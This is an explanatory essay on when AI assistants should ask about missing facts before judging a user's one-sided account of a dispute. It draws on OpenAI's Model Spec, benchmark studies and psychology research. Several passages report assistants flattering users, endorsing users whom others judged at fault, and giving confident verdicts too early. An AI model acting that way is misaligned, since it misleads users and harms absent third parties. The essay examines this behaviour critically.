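# When an AI Assistant Should Investigate Missing Facts Before Giving a Verdict

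## Verdicts on incomplete accounts

People now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude about their own lives, including who was in the wrong in an argument or whether to confront a colleague. The assistant usually has only one person's account, limited to what that person typed or attached, so something is often missing. It can answer anyway, ask for more information, or answer conditionally. Which of these serves the user best depends on what is missing and why.

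Suppose a user writes that a business partner took £4,000 from their joint account without saying anything, and asks whether this is theft. The message is true, but it leaves out that in March the two of them agreed the partner could recover a £4,000 loan when there was enough cash.

Theft is a reasonable guess until the assistant learns of the March agreement, which makes the withdrawal look like a repayment that the partner failed to announce. Theft in English law requires dishonesty, and it is hard to call someone dishonest for collecting a debt on terms the other side accepted. Part of the complaint may still be fair, since there may not have been enough cash for the withdrawal, or a considerate partner might have sent a text first. But the agreement still changes the answer to the user's question.

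The *account* is what the user tells the assistant about the situation, including any documents or messages the user chooses to share. A screenshot of the bank statement would be part of the account, and it would make the story look better supported without making it more complete. A *verdict* is a judgement on what happened, who is at fault or what should be done, so "yes, this is theft" and "change the bank passwords tonight" are both verdicts. A *material fact* is one that would change the verdict if the assistant knew it. The March agreement is material to the question about theft, but it would not be material if the user had asked only how to download the bank statement.

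A *one-sided account* comes from one party to a matter in which another party has not been heard. Nearly every dispute reaches an assistant this way, and a one-sided account can still be completely fair. A *self-serving account* favours its teller by selection, emphasis or wording, whether or not the teller intends it. The £4,000 message does this mainly by selection, but also by the wording "took" and "without a word".

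A *premature verdict* is one that the assistant gives while an obtainable material fact is missing. The user knows about March and could mention it in reply to a single question, so that fact is obtainable. No question to the user will settle what the partner was thinking at the moment of the withdrawal, so not knowing it does not make a verdict premature.

### Three kinds of gap

The request itself may be unclear. A user who asks "Is this theft?" could want to know whether the partner committed a crime, whether the partner behaved badly, or whether to call the police. More facts about the money would not show which, but the user knows what they meant and has no reason to hide it.

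A user may also leave out a fact because they did not think to mention it. Suppose the partnership agreement lets either partner draw up to £5,000 without consulting the other, but the user signed it six years ago, has not opened it since, and doesn't know that the clause is relevant. An assistant with general knowledge of partnership disputes can see that such a clause might matter, and asking what the agreement permits would probably reveal it.

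The user also has a motive to leave out the March agreement, because it weakens their complaint. They may want a ruling to show to the partner, or they may have half forgotten a concession they now regret. The assistant cannot tell which from the message, and it does not need to, because the account is self-serving either way.

Different kinds of gap need different handling. When the request is unclear or the user has overlooked a detail, the user and the assistant want the same thing, and almost any sensible question will work. With a motivated omission, the user holds back a fact that would hurt their own case. They can easily answer no to "Is there anything else I should know?", while "Did you agree to this?" can sound like an accusation, even to honest users. A method that works well for unclear requests may therefore help little in the £4,000 case.

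### How training shapes the answer

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. The trained model can continue almost any document, including one in which somebody gives terrible advice. *Post-training* is the work developers do afterwards to turn the model into an assistant. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public statement of how it wants its models to behave, says that the company fine-tunes them (trains them further) on text laid out as conversations in which the model plays one participant.

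Much of post-training consists of *learning from human preferences*. Usually, people compare several answers to the same message and choose the best one, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. OpenAI has also used ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on ChatGPT's responses. *Reinforcement learning* uses such judgements to score the model's answers, and adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. A program can score the answer to a sum by checking the result, but it cannot check whether the partner stole £4,000.

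So what the model learns from ratings depends heavily on what raters can see. A hired rater who reads the £4,000 message knows no more about March than the assistant does. To that rater, a reply that asks whether the two had ever discussed withdrawals or debts may look unfinished next to a warm, decisive one saying the partner had no right to the money. If raters lean that way and nothing else in training corrects for it, the model will learn to give premature verdicts, though nobody intended it to. The user who clicks thumbs-up does know about March, but has the least reason to mark down an answer for overlooking it.

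*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to please its users at the expense of accuracy or of their real interests. The best-known episode began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update. In a passage from its review that Willison (2025) quoted, the company conceded that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which had not been a primary focus. Other developers have the same problem with personal advice. In a study that Willison also quoted, Anthropic, which makes Claude, found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships.

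Sycophancy makes premature verdicts more likely, but it is a separate fault, and training a model to disagree more does not teach it to notice missing facts. An assistant that is not sycophantic could reason carefully from the £4,000 message, conclude that the withdrawal was probably theft, and be wrong because the message left out a relevant fact. It could also contradict the user too early, for example by saying that partners cannot steal from a joint account.

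### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

In its October 2025 guidance, OpenAI tells the assistant to consider uncertainty, state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. OpenAI assumes that the assistant "rarely has complete knowledge of the user's intent, values, or context", and wants it to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of a question. Before turning to the user, the assistant should try to fill the gap from the conversation or from trusted outside sources, such as a file search. It can also state or confirm its assumptions, make an informed guess, take a cautious course, suggest how more information would improve the answer, or combine any of these with a question.

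The assistant should typically attempt the request and tell the user what further information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too ambiguous or difficult with the information available. On this view, trivial questions waste people's time, and the assistant does better to state an assumption that the user can correct. People disagree about how readily an assistant should ask first, and OpenAI gives its instruction to attempt the request first the weakest of its five levels of authority, "guideline", so context alone can override it.

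The guideline works fairly well for the £4,000 message. An accusation of theft can end a business, so a wrong assumption could do serious harm, and a question is worth the few seconds it takes. A file search is unlikely to find an agreement made in conversation. The assistant could also answer on a stated assumption, such as "If you had not agreed to any withdrawal, this may be theft." That works well for a user who has simply forgotten March, because the condition reminds them. A user who left March out on purpose can ignore the condition and show the partner the rest.

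None of OpenAI's worked examples involves a user who stands to gain from leaving out information. One user wants help with a Valentine's card but gives no details about the husband, and the approved reply asks for some. Another asks about colleges in Rochester, and the assistant should assume New York and say so. When a user asks about the roster of "the giants", the assistant should ask which team. When a user sends a photo of a pill bottle that is too blurred to read, it should ask for the name of the medicine. In each case, the user would gladly clarify the request or supply the missing detail.

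Other parts of the same document only partly close this gap. OpenAI instructs the assistant not to be sycophantic, and specifies that the factual content of an answer should not change with how the user phrases the question. An assistant that sided with the user because the user sounded aggrieved would break that rule. But if the partner wrote in separately, the partner would mention March. The two accounts would then contain different facts, so an assistant could follow the rule and still tell each of them that they were in the right.

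OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes for uncertain questions, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It lists private information among the reasons a definitive answer may be impossible. A flat "yes, it's theft" would be a confident wrong answer, but only someone who knew about March could recognize that, and the assistant might believe the answer was right.

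One example does concern a verdict about another person. A user is unsure what a change in feelings means for a relationship, and OpenAI marks it as a violation for the assistant to reply that merely asking the question shows things are over. The approved reply invites the user to think back to when things began to change. That question could also bring out facts relevant to a verdict, but OpenAI justifies it on grounds of autonomy, because the assistant should not make the decision for the user, and does not address whether the assistant had heard enough to judge.

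On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the motive as good judgement in situations that instructions do not explicitly address, and the £4,000 message is one. The most relevant addition is a section on considering context carefully, which mainly covers memories, earlier conversations, files and tool output. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the model should keep what the user said apart from what it inferred. It should disclose its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently, when matters are unclear or sensitive or an action is expensive.

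Separating statements from inferences is useful well beyond memory. The user said that the partner took the money and gave no notice. The verdict of theft also depends on an inference that the partner had no permission. An assistant that separated the two would know to ask whether the partner had permission.

Cornelißen also relays an example from the new text in which an agent pays a user's bills automatically but checks with the user when a payee's bank details have changed. This is closer to suspicion than the blurred pill bottle example, but the possible deceiver is an outsider, and the user has every reason to help.

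*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (日本時事新聞, 2026) compares the revised Model Spec with the preceding version, of August 2026. Under the value of care, OpenAI now recognises that the model's work affects people who appear in a task, as well as the user. The absent business partner is such a person, so the assistant has a reason to ask that does not depend on the user's convenience. The article also describes a user who once asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse and now wants a lava cake. Placing the order straight away and refusing outright both count as violations. The approved reply is to ask whether the user is making a deliberate exception.

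OpenAI kept objectivity as one of its stronger defaults. Users may explicitly ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks they want to hear, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The user in the £4,000 case would surely like a yes, but they have not asked the model to argue for one.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version close to the old in philosophy and practice, and noted that the model should still seek clarification as needed. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, so neither the model nor the reader can learn from them what to do in difficult cases. This criticism applies to the lava cake example, where the whole history is in view and only the user's present intention is in doubt. He also quotes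 the new text's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". An assistant that silently concluded that the user was hiding something, and slanted its answer to compensate, would be making a similar mistake about facts. Asking is more respectful and lets the user correct the assistant's assumption.

Anthropic describes what it wants from Claude in a document it calls a constitution. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI writes principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue. An assistant trained Anthropic's way has to work out how a general idea of fairness applies to a specific question about March. That may carry over better to cases nobody wrote down, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to say which sentence of the constitution a premature verdict violates.

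A written rule does not guarantee the behaviour. Alongside the October 2026 text, OpenAI acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published that March, gives some of the reasons: training can lag behind the text, it can never cover every situation, and a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. For instance, a model could learn from the Rochester example to look for words with two meanings. It would then answer the £4,000 message without investigating, because that message has no ambiguous word that would prompt it to check.

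## How often assistants answer before they have the facts

When a request leaves out something important, assistants rarely ask about it. The most direct measurement comes from VagueBench, a test that Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*. They started with more than 100,000 real queries to a commercial AI assistant, shared with users' consent, and kept the 4,930 that were complete enough to work with. Language models then listed each user's goals and the details of how they wanted them met. The average query contained 1.36 goals and 4.63 details.

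The researchers delete parts of a complete query, so they know exactly what is missing. In one example, the complete query is a request for a summary of an article in five bullet points, with a focus on the economic implications. The milder version hides only the goal, replacing the request for a summary with "work on" and keeping the five bullet points and the focus. The harsher version is just "Help me work on this article". On average, the milder versions keep 77% of the original information and the harsher ones keep 19%.

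A language model, called the *simulated user*, plays the person who wrote the query and holds the deleted items. It reveals an item only when the assistant asks a question that matches it, and answers any other question with a reply such as "you decide for me". In one case the assistant sees only "Palo Alto Japanese food". The deleted items specify a business dinner near University Avenue, at about $120 a head, preferably in a private room. If the assistant asks about the budget, it learns only the budget. The conversation ends when the assistant answers, when there are no items left to reveal, or after ten turns.

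Zhang and colleagues report three measures:

- The *ask rate* is the share of conversations in which the assistant asks a question before it answers.
- *Information recovered per turn* is the number of deleted items the assistant draws out, divided by the number of turns it spends asking. It covers only the conversations in which the assistant asked.
- *Answer coverage* compares the final answer with the complete query. It combines precision P (how much of what the answer assumes is right) with recall R (how much of what the user wanted the answer covers) as 2PR/(P + R). An answer that meets two of five requirements, and half of whose assumptions are right, has a recall of 0.4, a precision of 0.5 and a coverage of 0.44.

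They tested seven models on 250 queries in each version.

| Model | Ask rate, goal hidden | Ask rate, most information hidden | Answer coverage, most information hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% | 0.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0% | 3.6% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.36 |
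| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.35 |

GPT-5.4 has the highest figure in the table, at 27 queries out of 250. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models have no consistent advantage. Among the four open models, whose names give their size in billions of parameters, the ask rate rises slightly with size, but only from three questions in 250 to nine on the harsher queries. The commercial models have much better answer coverage than the open ones but ask only a little more often, so their advantage comes mostly from better guessing. That helps with restaurants, where a sensible default may please the user. It would not help with the £4,000 message, because an assistant has no good way to guess that the partners made an agreement in March.

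When the models did ask, they often asked about the wrong thing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked questions on 22 of the queries with a hidden goal and recovered only 0.08 items per turn. Recovery was higher on the harsher queries, where almost any question would recover something. GPT-5.4 recovered 0.65 items per turn on those and Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 0.80, though Gemini's figure comes from nine conversations.

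Telling a model to ask more questions is easy but not very useful. With a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that encouraged questions, Qwen3.5-27B asked about 38.4% of the queries with a hidden goal and 42.8% of the complete queries, up from 1.6% for each. The prompt made the model ask more often without making it any better at detecting when something was missing. The researchers' own training method, DialogGRPO, separated the two cases far better.

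Some of the low ask rates are defensible, given OpenAI's guideline to attempt most requests first. VagueBench labels each first reply "ask" or "answer", with no separate label for an answer that states an assumption. To check that the vague queries deserved a question, two graduate students judged 100 of them. Each student agreed that a question was warranted for at least 96% of the milder ones and all of the harsher ones. However, the students saw the complete query next to the vague one, so they knew what was missing. This probably made a question seem more necessary than it would to someone who saw only "work on this article, five bullet points".

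The results also leave out the newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, which may ask more questions. The simulated user is unusually helpful. It never refuses to answer a relevant question, changes the subject or distorts the truth, so VagueBench covers unclear requests and forgotten details but not facts that a user has a motive to leave out.

### Questions about what someone meant

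Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, studied questions closer to a verdict on another person. They wrote 24 short prompts about ambiguous behaviour in early romances, between teachers and students, at work and between friends. In one, a date laughed all evening but said goodbye without mentioning another meeting. In another, a supervisor has been cold in two meetings, though nothing explicit happened. Half of the prompts were in the first person, and the other half described comparable situations from outside. The researchers sent each prompt once to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash, collecting 72 responses.

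Nine of the 72 responses kept the uncertainty open, which required acknowledging it, not settling on one reading, and giving no advice that presupposed one. In 29 responses, the model committed to one account of what had happened, either by reinforcing the user's suspicion or by replacing it with a different, equally confident explanation.

Responses more often closed the question with advice, which appeared in 63 of them. One prompt asked whether a friend who had not repaid a debt had forgotten it or was avoiding the subject. Gemini said which way it leaned, then recommended a direct but gentle conversation. Yuan and colleagues point out that this advice treats the debt as a bit of awkwardness the two friends can get past, which is only one possibility.

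They also found 63 responses that used words like "maybe" and "it seems" but still supported only one reading. Claude wrote this way in 22 of its 24 responses. Such hedging is easy to mistake for a *conditional verdict*, which states the unconfirmed facts it rests on and how it would change if they were different. "It's possible that your partner has stolen from you" is only hedged. It doesn't tell the user that a prior agreement would change the answer, and someone who already suspects theft will probably read it as a yes.

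Who tells the story seems to matter too. The models built up the suggested interpretation in 13 of 36 first-person responses, compared with 7 of 36 third-person ones. They replaced it with a different story in three first-person responses and six third-person ones. The difference was largest for teachers and students, where the models went along with the teller in four of nine first-person responses and none of nine third-person ones. If this holds up, a user could get a less sympathetic verdict on the same facts by writing "a student says" instead of "I". Sycophancy cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the models still settled on an answer when there was no aggrieved user to please.

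This is a small study of models from March 2025, with prompts inspired by the first author's own experiences. The same author coded the responses, and the paper reports no check by a second coder. Its counts also conflict. It counts nine responses as open, meaning that they contain neither presumptuous advice nor one-sided hedging. But only nine responses lacked presumptuous advice, eight from Claude and one from GPT, and only two of Claude's responses avoided one-sided hedging. So at most three responses could have been open. Correcting the count would strengthen the main finding, but the conflict suggests that the exact percentages deserve little weight.

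Most of these answers were overconfident rather than premature. The user cannot say why the supervisor was cold, so asking them would not settle it. But they may well know whether the supervisor was cold to everyone that week, and an assistant could ask that before offering a theory.

### Whose side the verdict takes

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often such verdicts favor the user across 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. For each model, they divided the number of replies that explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do by the number that explicitly took a position on it.

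The paper's best-known result is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", where 49% means 49 percentage points. On 3,027 general advice questions, human advisers endorsed the user 39% of the time. The paper's chart labels each bar with the difference from that baseline, and the average difference is 48, so the models endorsed the user about 87% of the time. A relative increase of 49% would have put their rate at about 58%. The Decoder, a technology news site, also read the chart in percentage points, with differences from 38 for Mistral-7B to 55 for one of the Llama models.

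The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had found the poster at fault, yet the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. On a third set, of 6,560 statements about problematic actions such as faking a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

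These figures are weaker evidence about missing facts than they might seem. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that for the Reddit posts they told the models to output only one of two verdict codes and cut them off after two tokens (short pieces of text), so no model could have asked a question. When the researchers let the models answer freely, the endorsement rate was 56%, but that figure again counts only replies that took a side. On the general advice questions, the median model took an explicit side in 885 of 3,027 cases. The other replies were neutral or only implied approval, and the researchers did not count how many contained a question.

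The Reddit voters also had only the author's account, and it was enough for them to decide against the author. So a model that sided with the author had usually given too little weight to facts it already had. This is sycophancy, and asking better questions would not necessarily fix it. An assistant that learns about the March agreement by asking still has to be willing to tell the user that it matters.

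Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how a flattering verdict affects people. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone rated, on seven-point scales, how much they thought they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

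In the imagined conflicts, people who read an endorsement felt more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points, and were less willing to repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 1.03 points. In the real conflicts, the differences were 1.04 and 0.49 points. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement. Even so, participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. This supports the worry that training on users' ratings rewards verdicts users like.

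The experiments compared two opposite verdicts without a neutral condition, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism, or what would have happened if the chatbot had withheld judgement until it knew more. In the live chats, the researchers had instructed the chatbot beforehand to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. Participants do not seem to have noticed. According to the preprint, 7% of those who talked to the flattering chatbot spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, as did 8% of those who talked to the critical one. A user may be unable to tell whether a verdict rests on their account or was decided in advance.

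### What happens when the user leaves things out

The harm of answering too early can be measured better in medicine, because doctors can say what the right answer was. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave them written descriptions of everyday medical situations. Participants had to decide what care they needed, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

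Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group had 1.76 times the users' odds of naming one. The models alone identified the right level of care in 56.3% of cases. Their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

Underspecified symptoms explain only part of the fall from 94.9% to 34.5% that Zhang and colleagues attribute to them. In their conversations with participants, the models mentioned at least one relevant condition in 66 to 73% of cases, depending on the model. So roughly 26 percentage points of the fall occurred between the full scenario and the conversation, and about 34 between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models typically suggested about two conditions, only a third of them correct, and participants were not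 good at picking the right one.

Missing information still did a lot of damage. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned further symptoms later, either because the model asked or unprompted. In the other nine they added nothing, although the full description was available to them throughout. These users had no reason to hide anything. They simply did not know which symptoms mattered, and Bean and colleagues note that doctors interview patients for exactly this reason. (One participant did seem to hold information back, in order to test the model's suggestions against it later.)

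The researchers also repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than the real participants, and their results on each scenario did not predict how real people would do. This is a reason to be cautious about VagueBench, whose simulated user always has the missing detail ready. An assistant may find it harder to get that detail from a real person.

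Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models would probably do better on the scenarios when working without users. It is less clear whether their users would also do better, because much of the loss in performance happened in the exchange between user and model.

### When the facts arrive late

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) found that when an assistant answers early, the user's corrections often come too late. The researchers took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising documents, and split each into small pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. One conversation opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The user says only later that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that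 two melt every 15 minutes. The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models.

The models scored about 90% on average when they received the whole instruction at the start, and 65% when they received it in pieces over several turns. Laban and colleagues also report an average drop of 39%, which later papers tend to quote. This is a relative loss averaged over models and tasks, not a drop in percentage points, so a fall in score from 40 to 20 counts as 50%.

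The models kept 95% of their original performance when all the pieces came in a single message as a list, so the splitting itself did little harm. They did worse when the pieces were spread over a conversation, because they tended to propose a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their own earlier answers after the user had supplied the real facts.

Results also varied more between runs. Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times. The best runs were only 16% worse than with the full instruction, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. So the models could still do the tasks, but they had trouble recovering from an early mistake. Two models that reason at length before they reply, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to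 contain more assumptions.

In a follow-up experiment, the simulated user ended the conversation by repeating everything it had said so far in one message. This raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59% to 77%, still below the 93% it scored when it got the same information at the start. The earlier conversation was still lowering its score, even though the model now had every fact.

This is a problem for assistants that ask questions, because questions also spread the facts over several turns. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became less reliable even when the researchers split the instruction into only two pieces. Asking before answering at least keeps the assistant's own wrong guess out of the conversation. Gathering the facts before judging them probably also helps. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a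 new conversation.

The tasks were all analytical, with answers that a program could score, and none involved judging a person. The simulated user volunteered a new piece of information at each turn, whether or not the model asked, and had supplied everything by the end. Laban and colleagues think real conversations go worse. There is some disagreement about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models are capable enough but misread what the user intends, and they report a method that significantly reduces the loss across several models. If they are right, the problem may be easier to fix than the original results suggested.

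Nobody in these experiments had a stake in the first answer. A user who hears that the £4,000 was stolen may never mention March, and may confront the partner before the assistant can correct itself.

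## Recognising an incomplete or self-serving account

Even honest people slant their accounts of their own conflicts in fairly predictable ways. For *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict* (1990), the psychologists Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman collected people's accounts of a time someone had angered them and a time they had angered someone else. People who had given offence generally presented their behaviour as understandable and treated the offence as a single incident that was over. Injured parties tended to describe the offence as arbitrary or senseless, and placed it in a longer history, with harm that was still going on.

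Several of the findings fit the idea that an injured person often says nothing through a series of provocations and then reacts to all of them at once. The other person sees only the last provocation and thinks the reaction is excessive. Both could sincerely describe this to an assistant, and their accounts would differ mainly in where they start.

These accounts described different events, so the researchers could not check them against what had happened, and people may have picked different kinds of incident for the two roles. *The construction of victim and perpetrator memories* (Stillwell and Baumeister, 1997) avoided this problem by giving everyone the same story. Participants read it while identifying with the victim or the perpetrator, then retold it in their own words. Both groups distorted it to about the same extent, and significantly more than a control group, especially by leaving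 out facts that did not suit their side. Perpetrators emphasised mitigating circumstances and their own kindness, and left out facts that showed how serious the offence was. Victims emphasised its severity and played down anything good the perpetrator had done. The pattern appeared in all three studies, including one in which some participants were told to be as accurate as possible.

These participants had nothing to gain from the omissions, since they had only imagined being in the story. The £4,000 message fits the victims' pattern. The partner would probably mention the loan and forget the lack of notice.

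Asking a user for the whole history may not correct a one-sided account. According to *Asymmetric memory for harming versus being harmed*, people recall more occasions when someone wronged them than when they wronged someone else, because being wronged feels worse. So even a user who tries to be thorough may mostly remember their partner's offences.

### Two readings of the same file

People also disagree when they have the same information. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series of experiments and concludes that people evaluate information selectively, in their own favour. In the experiments, two participants played the plaintiff and defendant in a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, then guessed what a real judge had awarded after reading it, with a reward for a close guess. On average,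 plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice as high as defendants'.

Autor's (2006) lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describe an experiment in which some participants learned their role before reading the file, and others only after reading it and making their guesses. The researchers expected more disagreement in the first group because they thought it was easier to read with a bias than to revise an unbiased estimate later. They concluded from the results that the bias does cause negotiations to fail.

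Telling people about the bias did not help. They expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. Making people look for weaknesses in their own case did help. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) ran the lawsuit experiment with 49 pairs of business students. In 23 of the pairs, each student read a short warning that people often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then had to list the weaknesses in theirs.

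| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The remaining gap of $4,676 is small enough to be chance. The failure rates come from nine out of 26 pairs and one out of 23, so the true effect could be much smaller than it looks. The warning also told students that judges' awards are often worse than people expect, which may have changed their guesses directly. But in the earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect by itself, so writing the list probably made most of the difference.

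An assistant could ask the user to list the weaknesses in their own case, or list them itself. It has no money at stake, but its judgement may still be biased in the user's favour. In a study of 468 American law students, Stark and Milyavsky report that earlier research found lawyers and law students made self-serving judgements of fairness even when they were only representing a client. An assistant may be in a similar position if it reads the £4,000 message as a request to help the user.

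### Why listeners miss what is missing

Listeners rarely feel they lack information. *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) asked 1,261 Americans whether a school whose water supply was drying up should merge with another school. The control group read an article with three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and the three arguments for only one side.

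People with half the arguments rated their information as adequate as did people with all the arguments, with an estimated difference of 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval from -0.02 to 0.02). They also felt just as competent to decide and were slightly more confident in their decision, at 71 on a 100-point scale compared with 65 in the control group.

Their decisions depended heavily on which half they had read. In the control group, 55% recommended merging. The share was 33 percentage points higher among people who had read only the arguments for merging, and 32 points lower among those who had read only the arguments against. People in every group expected most others to agree with them.

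Half of the people who had read one-sided articles then read the missing arguments. About two-thirds kept their original recommendation, but enough people switched that overall support for merging came close to the control group's, and confidence fell a little. Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that first impressions would be harder to shift. They suspect people changed their minds easily because the school was fictional and nobody had strong views about it. Someone who already believes their partner is a thief will probably be harder to persuade.

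Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge that their participants could not have known anything was missing. An assistant is better placed because it can see that only one party has spoken, but knowing this may not be enough. In an experiment published in 1996 by Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and Amos Tversky, people judged legal disputes after reading either one side's arguments or both sides'. Those who read one side knew this, and could have worked out much of what the other side would say. They still leaned towards the side they had read, and were more confident than people who had read both. This is a reason to give an assistant a definite procedure instead of a reminder that there are two sides to every story.

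### Finding the gap

The assistant starts from the verdict and lists what must be true for it to hold, then marks each item as observed, inferred or absent. An item is *observed* if the user saw or heard it, or has supplied a record of it. It is *inferred* if the user or the assistant concluded it from something else, and *absent* if nothing in the account bears on it.

Suppose a user writes, "My business partner took £4,000 from our joint account without a word. Is this theft?" The answer is yes only if roughly the following is true.

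| Condition | Status | Basis in the account |
|---|---|---|
| £4,000 left the account | Observed | The user has presumably seen the balance or the statement |
| The partner moved it | Inferred | Perhaps only two people have access |
| Some of the money was the user's | Inferred | The account is joint |
| The partner meant to keep it | Inferred | The user wrote "took" |
| The partner had no permission | Inferred | The partner gave no notice on the day |
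| The partner did not honestly believe they were entitled to it | Absent | The user mentions no debts, drawings or expenses |

Most of the inferences are reasonable, but the one about permission is weak. People often have permission to do things they don't announce, and "without a word" covers only the time around the withdrawal. The last condition has no support. If either of these two conditions fails, the withdrawal is probably not theft, so both matter more than, say, proof that the partner made the transfer.

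The assistant should also separate descriptions from labels. For example, it could replace "took" with "transferred", which fits both a theft and a repayment. Psychological labels can hide even more. Suppose the user had added that the partner was "gaslighting" them (manipulating them into doubting their own memory or judgement) about the money. The assistant needs to know what the partner said. If it was "We agreed this in March," the label has hidden the partner's defence, which is the most important fact in the dispute. The user may still be right, because people do lie about past agreements, but the assistant cannot tell that from the label.

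Gaps in the timeline can also suggest that an account is incomplete or self-serving. The £4,000 message describes the withdrawal but nothing before or after it, so the assistant doesn't know how the money got into the account, whether either partner had lent the business anything, or whether the user has asked the partner about the withdrawal. These omissions are weak evidence of slant, because any short message leaves out most of the history. A gap in the middle of a detailed account is stronger evidence, for instance when a user describes every conversation in January, February and April but none in March.

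Quotations and screenshots need similar care. Suppose the user pastes one text from the partner: "Yes, I moved it. I'm not going through this again." The word "again" implies an earlier conversation that the user has not described. A screenshot may begin with a reply to a message that isn't shown, or its timestamps may reveal a gap of several hours. People crop screenshots for ordinary reasons, including privacy, so the assistant should only note that the record is incomplete.

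The last step is to state the absent party's best explanation, using everything the user has observed. The partner might have been collecting a debt, taking an agreed share of the profits or paying a supplier. Most of these explanations involve permission or a claim to the money, which are also the two weakest items in the table.

This last step has the best experimental support. Babcock and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that asking people to consider arguments against their own view reduced a wide range of biases. In one study, participants told to "consider the opposite" no longer interpreted new evidence in favour of what they already believed. These experiments tested people, though, and a language model could follow the same instruction by producing a weak explanation and dismissing it. The explanation should be one that the partner would accept as their own.

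### A gap does not show that the user is lying

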